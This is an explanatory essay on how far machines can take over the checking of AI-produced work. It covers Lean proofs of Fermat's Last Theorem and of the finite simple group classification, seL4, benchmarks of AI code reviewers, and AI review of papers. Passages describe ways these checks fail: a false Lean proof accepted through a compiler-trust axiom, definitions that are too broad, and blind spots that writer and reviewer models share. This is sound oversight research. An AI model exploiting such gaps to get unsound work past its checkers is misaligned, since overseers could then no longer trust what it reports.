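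Some questions may also be beyond all the jurors. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that a sophisticated argument may depend on concepts the judge cannot understand. A debater can sometimes avoid this problem by reducing the concept to a mechanical procedure that the judge can follow, such as a rule for combining probabilities. But the judge must first accept that the procedure is sound, and the debater may be unable to convince them.

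## How much of the checking can machines take over?

In a debate, a person still settles the step that the debaters dispute. If the work is a mathematical proof or a claim about a program, a computer can check every step instead, as long as someone writes the work in a language the computer can process. An AI model can read other work and report problems, as AI reviewers now do for most pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. Both methods leave some checking for people, and the amount depends on the task.

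### How a proof assistant works

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, which most of the recent projects use, the user writes definitions, states a theorem and supplies a proof. Lean translates the proof into a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows the rules of logic. As with SAT proofs, nobody has to trust whatever produced the proof, because the kernel rejects a wrong step whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

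Anyone who wants to rely on the theorem still has to check its statement, the definitions the statement uses, and the *trusted core*, which consists of the kernel and the axioms (the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof).

A valid proof can establish a statement that doesn't capture what was intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 5 as 0. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets a balance fall below zero, and a programmer represents balances as natural numbers. The theorem is then true of any program, including one that lets a customer with £2 withdraw £5. Lean's kernel rightly accepts the proof, but the proof doesn't show that the software prevents overdrafts.

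### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. The published proof is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of about 13 million lines in 11 days in August 2026. According to the accompanying timeline, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

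At 200 lines an hour, reading the proof once would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Nobody has to read it to know that the theorem is true. The final statement mentions only positive integers, addition and powers, so a mistaken definition in the middle of the proof can't change what it means. Such a mistake could make the proof fail the machine's check, but if the proof passes, the theorem still holds.

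While the agents worked, their platform compiled each theorem separately, assuming the theorems it depended on were true. Afterwards the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and built them as one project, which fails if the final theorem depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A tool called comparator confirmed that the statement matched a reference file and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. The proof also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that other programmers wrote in Rust, so a flaw in Lean's kernel would matter only if nanoda had a matching one. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, about a forty-fifth of the time the agents took to write the proof.

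Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a project to formalise the theorem by a more modern route. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool. In case the agents had exploited a flaw in Lean, he also asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the lines it returned, which numbered about 100, or roughly one in every 130,000 lines of the code.

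The run used about six billion output tokens. The Next Web estimates that this cost $300,000, based on a comparable model's list price of $50 per million. The estimate leaves out input tokens and staff time, and Anthropic's own costs would be lower than list price.

### A false proof that Lean accepted

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) traces the error to the two ways Lean can evaluate an expression, which are following its logical definition and, much faster, running compiled code. When a function that extracts part of a string was given an extremely large position, the definition returned an empty string but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that an empty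 string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The false proof relied on a command that tells Lean to trust its compiler, not on a fault in the kernel. Lean records this as an extra axiom, so anyone who lists the theorem's axioms sees four instead of three. The check takes seconds, but people have to know to do it. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

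### When the statement itself is long

A *group* is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The *finite simple groups* are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification is a theorem that lists them. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which formalised the theorem in 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. If the agents used as many tokens per line as Claude did for Fermat's Last Theorem, at the same price per token, the computing would have cost about $1 million.

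The statement of this theorem contains the whole list: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 infinite families of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Someone who wants to know what the agents proved must check the definition of every entry. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, so nobody can check its definition by writing out the group.

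If a definition in the list left out a group that belongs there, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. A definition that lets in too much is more dangerous. Suppose one of the sixteen families, as written in Lean, contained every group of even order. The theorem would then follow easily from Walter Feit and John Thompson's 1963 result that every finite simple group except the cyclic ones has even order. The kernel would accept the proof, even though the theorem proved would be far weaker than the real classification.

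A statement written by someone other than the prover gives some protection. A Lean proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem was tested against such a statement in July 2026 and passed, according to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages. The maintainers of a public benchmark had already posted their own version of the statement as a challenge, and comparator tested the proof against it. According to comparator's documentation, also on Reservoir, a file may contain different definitions from the ones a reader would expect, so a match between two statements doesn't settle what they mean.

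Machine checking can save a great deal of time when results come with formal proofs. About 325 of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October have proof code. If a specialist takes an hour to compare each formal statement with the claim in the paper, all 325 would take 325 hours. If reading and checking a manuscript takes 20 hours, they would take 6,500 hours.

Formalising the classification also uncovered mistakes that people had missed for decades. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, about one per 440 pages, as well as many typographical errors and missing conditions. The most substantial was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) notes that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues)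 describes how the project worked around the faulty argument.

### Correct but hard to use

Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, and he says the Lean version adds nothing to the mathematics. He values it as a sign that AI systems can now formalise new research as it appears. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), his announcement of the result, the theorem was the last entry on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise.

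People who want to build on such a proof need to read more than its final statement. Many of the theorems inside the Fermat proof have famous names, such as Ribet's and Mazur's, but cover only the special cases that the argument needs. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general results. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs.

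Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, currently accepts only human reviews. It had about 3,000 open contributions in September, and its reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code. So people would have to read any part of the 13 million lines that they wanted to add to the library, even though no one had to read them to establish the theorem.

Axiom has since tried to produce something easier to reuse with *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. It covers a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry in about 16 million lines, and links each Lean declaration to the matching passage in the original text. The links help people who import these definitions into their own theorems, because they need to check the ones their statements depend on.

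### Proofs about programs

The best-known large proof about software is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 its developers finished proving that the C code meets its formal specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including the tools and libraries that the team had to build first. The proof exposed 144 defects in C code that the team had already tested.

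The specification had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the program. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read it in 25 hours and the C code in 44, so machine checking saves much less reading here than it does for Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof gives stronger assurance than reading the code, because it covers every input and a reader may miss things. But it relied on assumptions that the team had not proved, including that the compiler and the hardware work correctly.

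The software engineer Adam Langley thinks AI changes how much work such proofs take. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) argues that once a statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents, so a language model can write the proof in any way that works. The seL4 engineers had to organise their proofs carefully so that they could repair them whenever the code changed, whereas a model can attempt a new proof.

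The Fermat run cost between two and three cents per line of proof at list prices. At that rate, 200,000 lines would cost about $5,000. This is only a rough guide to what a proof like seL4's would cost today, because AI-written proofs are often longer than human ones, and the seL4 team also had to change the C code and work out which properties to prove. But even ten times as much, $50,000, would be less than many engineers earn in a year.

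Writing the specification and checking that it captures the intended requirements would then account for most of the human effort. Few programs have a formal specification, and a new program, unlike Bun, has no older version to use as a substitute. Trying to prove a statement can expose some of its faults. Langley describes working for hours on a proof before realising that the statement was false. But omitting a requirement from a specification usually makes the proof easier, so a successful proof is not evidence that the specification is complete.

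### AI reviewers and known bugs

Companies increasingly use AI reviewers for the large amount of code that nobody has specified. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) measures how many real bugs these reviewers find. In a "lights-off" factory, AI systems write and review the code with little or no human supervision.

The researchers collected two kinds of bug from popular open-source projects. For the first, they searched more than 300,000 pull requests for comments in which a human reviewer had pointed out a bug that the author then fixed. For the second, they traced the lines repaired in bug fixes back to the pull requests that had introduced them. They used language models to discard unsuitable cases, then read a random sample of 40 bugs and judged 37 valid. The open-source part of the benchmark has 500 bugs of each kind.

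Each AI reviewer received the project as it stood before the change, along with the change itself, but wasn't told there was a bug. The reviewer wrote a ranked list of findings, and three language models voted on whether any of the first five described the known bug. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs and cost about $3 per review. A model from five months earlier found 47.7%.

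The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the change went in, and 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed. People had by definition caught all of the first group and none of the second, so people and AI together caught (100 + 64.2)/2, or 82.1%, averaged over the two groups.

This combined figure depends on the even split, which the researchers chose. If people catch 80% of bugs before a change goes in, and the AI finds 64.2% of the rest, the two together catch about 93%. If people catch only 30%, the total is about 75%. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed, which may be the hardest to find.

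The AI reviewers did much worse on 800 tasks from a large company's private code than on public projects, with drops of up to 25.5%. This was partly because more of the bugs in the private code were impossible to recognise from the changed lines alone. The models had also certainly not seen the private code in training, but may have seen the public projects. They did worse on large changes and on bugs that involved distant parts of a program.

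A prompt that encouraged the reviewer to explore the project improved detection by 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% but made each review more than five times as expensive.

The benchmark measures missed bugs, but people who use these tools also have to deal with wrong or trivial findings. If it takes five minutes to decide whether a finding is real, five findings take 25 minutes. Reading the benchmark's median change, 189 lines, takes 57 minutes at 200 lines an hour. Checking only the findings therefore saves about half an hour but misses whatever the AI missed, while doing both takes 82 minutes. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

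### Errors that the writer and the reviewer share

The changes in the benchmark date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote many of them. An AI reviewer may find a smaller share of the bugs in code that an AI wrote. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and would recognise 70 of them on a second look. If it corrects those before handing over the code, 30 remain. Another copy of the model that looks for the same things will find none of the 30, even if it finds 70% of the bugs in code that people wrote.

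*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that without a written specification, a model's review of model-written code is circular. The reviewer can check the code only against itself and against the reviewing model's assumptions, which the model that wrote the code probably shares.

Zietsman tested Claude on small Python functions with one planted bug each. In every run, Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a loop that ends one step too early. It did worse when the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular profession. One function calculated interest rates between two dates along a straight line, but bond traders use a different curve. Claude missed this in all five runs and raised an unrelated concern instead.

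A third experiment compared four AI reviewers built on models from three companies. The table shows how many times out of five runs each reviewer found the bug.

| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in gas trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
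| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex, which come from different companies, each found three of the five bugs. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed a given bug about 16% of the time. They missed the same two bugs, or 40%, so using Codex as well as Claude would have caught no more bugs. Claude missed the mistake in the fuel reserves and, in every run, stated the swapped values as the official rule.

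Short tests written from the correct convention caught every bug in all three experiments. This comparison favours the tests, because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. The experiments are also tiny, and their models are older than those Yang and colleagues tested. Still, the experiments illustrate a kind of knowledge that a second model may not add. If a rule appears only in a company's internal policy, neither the writer nor any reviewer can know it until a person writes it down.

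Copies of one model don't always share their mistakes. Bun's AI reviewers, which couldn't see the writer's reasoning, caught errors made by another copy of Claude. During the Fermat project, one Claude agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Giving reviewers different methods and information therefore seems to help, even when they have the same training. In the Fermat project, the kernel would also have kept a false lemma out of the proof, so an error the reviewers missed could only waste effort. A company that relies on AI review alone has no similar check for errors its reviewers miss.

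### Judging research

Scientific papers seldom come with a specification or a list of known errors, so researchers have to rely on experts' opinions of each criticism. The 45 scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be sound, and 48% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. No human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms.

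Pairs of AI reviewers also overlapped on more of their criticisms than pairs of human reviewers did (21% versus 3%), so a second AI reviewer adds fewer new points than a second person. Typical AI mistakes included not knowing a subfield's usual methods, losing track of long papers, and treating minor issues as serious.

Somebody still has to decide which criticisms are right. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes each. An AI review in the study had about four criticisms, so judging a review takes a scientist around 40 minutes. That is about as long as it takes to read an average paper in the sample once, which takes 35 minutes at 250 words a minute.

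Choosing which research to do is harder to check than a finished paper. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human. The margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A score slightly below 50% can be bad luck on a test this small, but these results give no sign that better models have better judgement of this kind. The experts' choices are also opinions and may be wrong.

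### What is left for people

The table compares what a person still has to check in each case. The hours assume the reading speeds used above.

| Work | What a person still checks | Time, compared with reading everything | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | one line and the list of axioms | minutes instead of 65,000 hours | a flaw shared by two kernels |
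| Classification of finite simple groups in Lean | the statement and the definition of every group on the list | far less than 43.1 million lines | a definition that is too broad |
| seL4 | the specification and the assumptions | 25 hours instead of 44 | a missing requirement |
| Code with an AI reviewer | up to five findings per change | 25 minutes instead of 57 | bugs the AI misses |
| Scientific paper with an AI reviewer | about four criticisms | about 40 minutes, similar to one reading | problems the AI doesn't raise |

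Formal proof saves the most checking work when the claim is short and the argument is long, as with many theorems. Its guarantee holds whether the producer is honest or deceptive. An AI reviewer works on almost anything a person can read but, like a human reviewer, offers no such guarantee.

Some tasks fall outside both methods. If an AI system writes a report on whether to buy a company, Lean could check the arithmetic, and an AI reviewer could compare the figures with the company's accounts. Neither can confirm that the forecast of next year's sales is sensible, or that the report addresses the risks that matter to the buyer. Nobody can state these requirements exactly enough to prove them, and there is no list of past errors from which to measure how often a reviewer catches such mistakes. Research proposals and the wording of a specification have the same problem, so neither method can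 check the judgement a person makes about the specification before accepting a proof.
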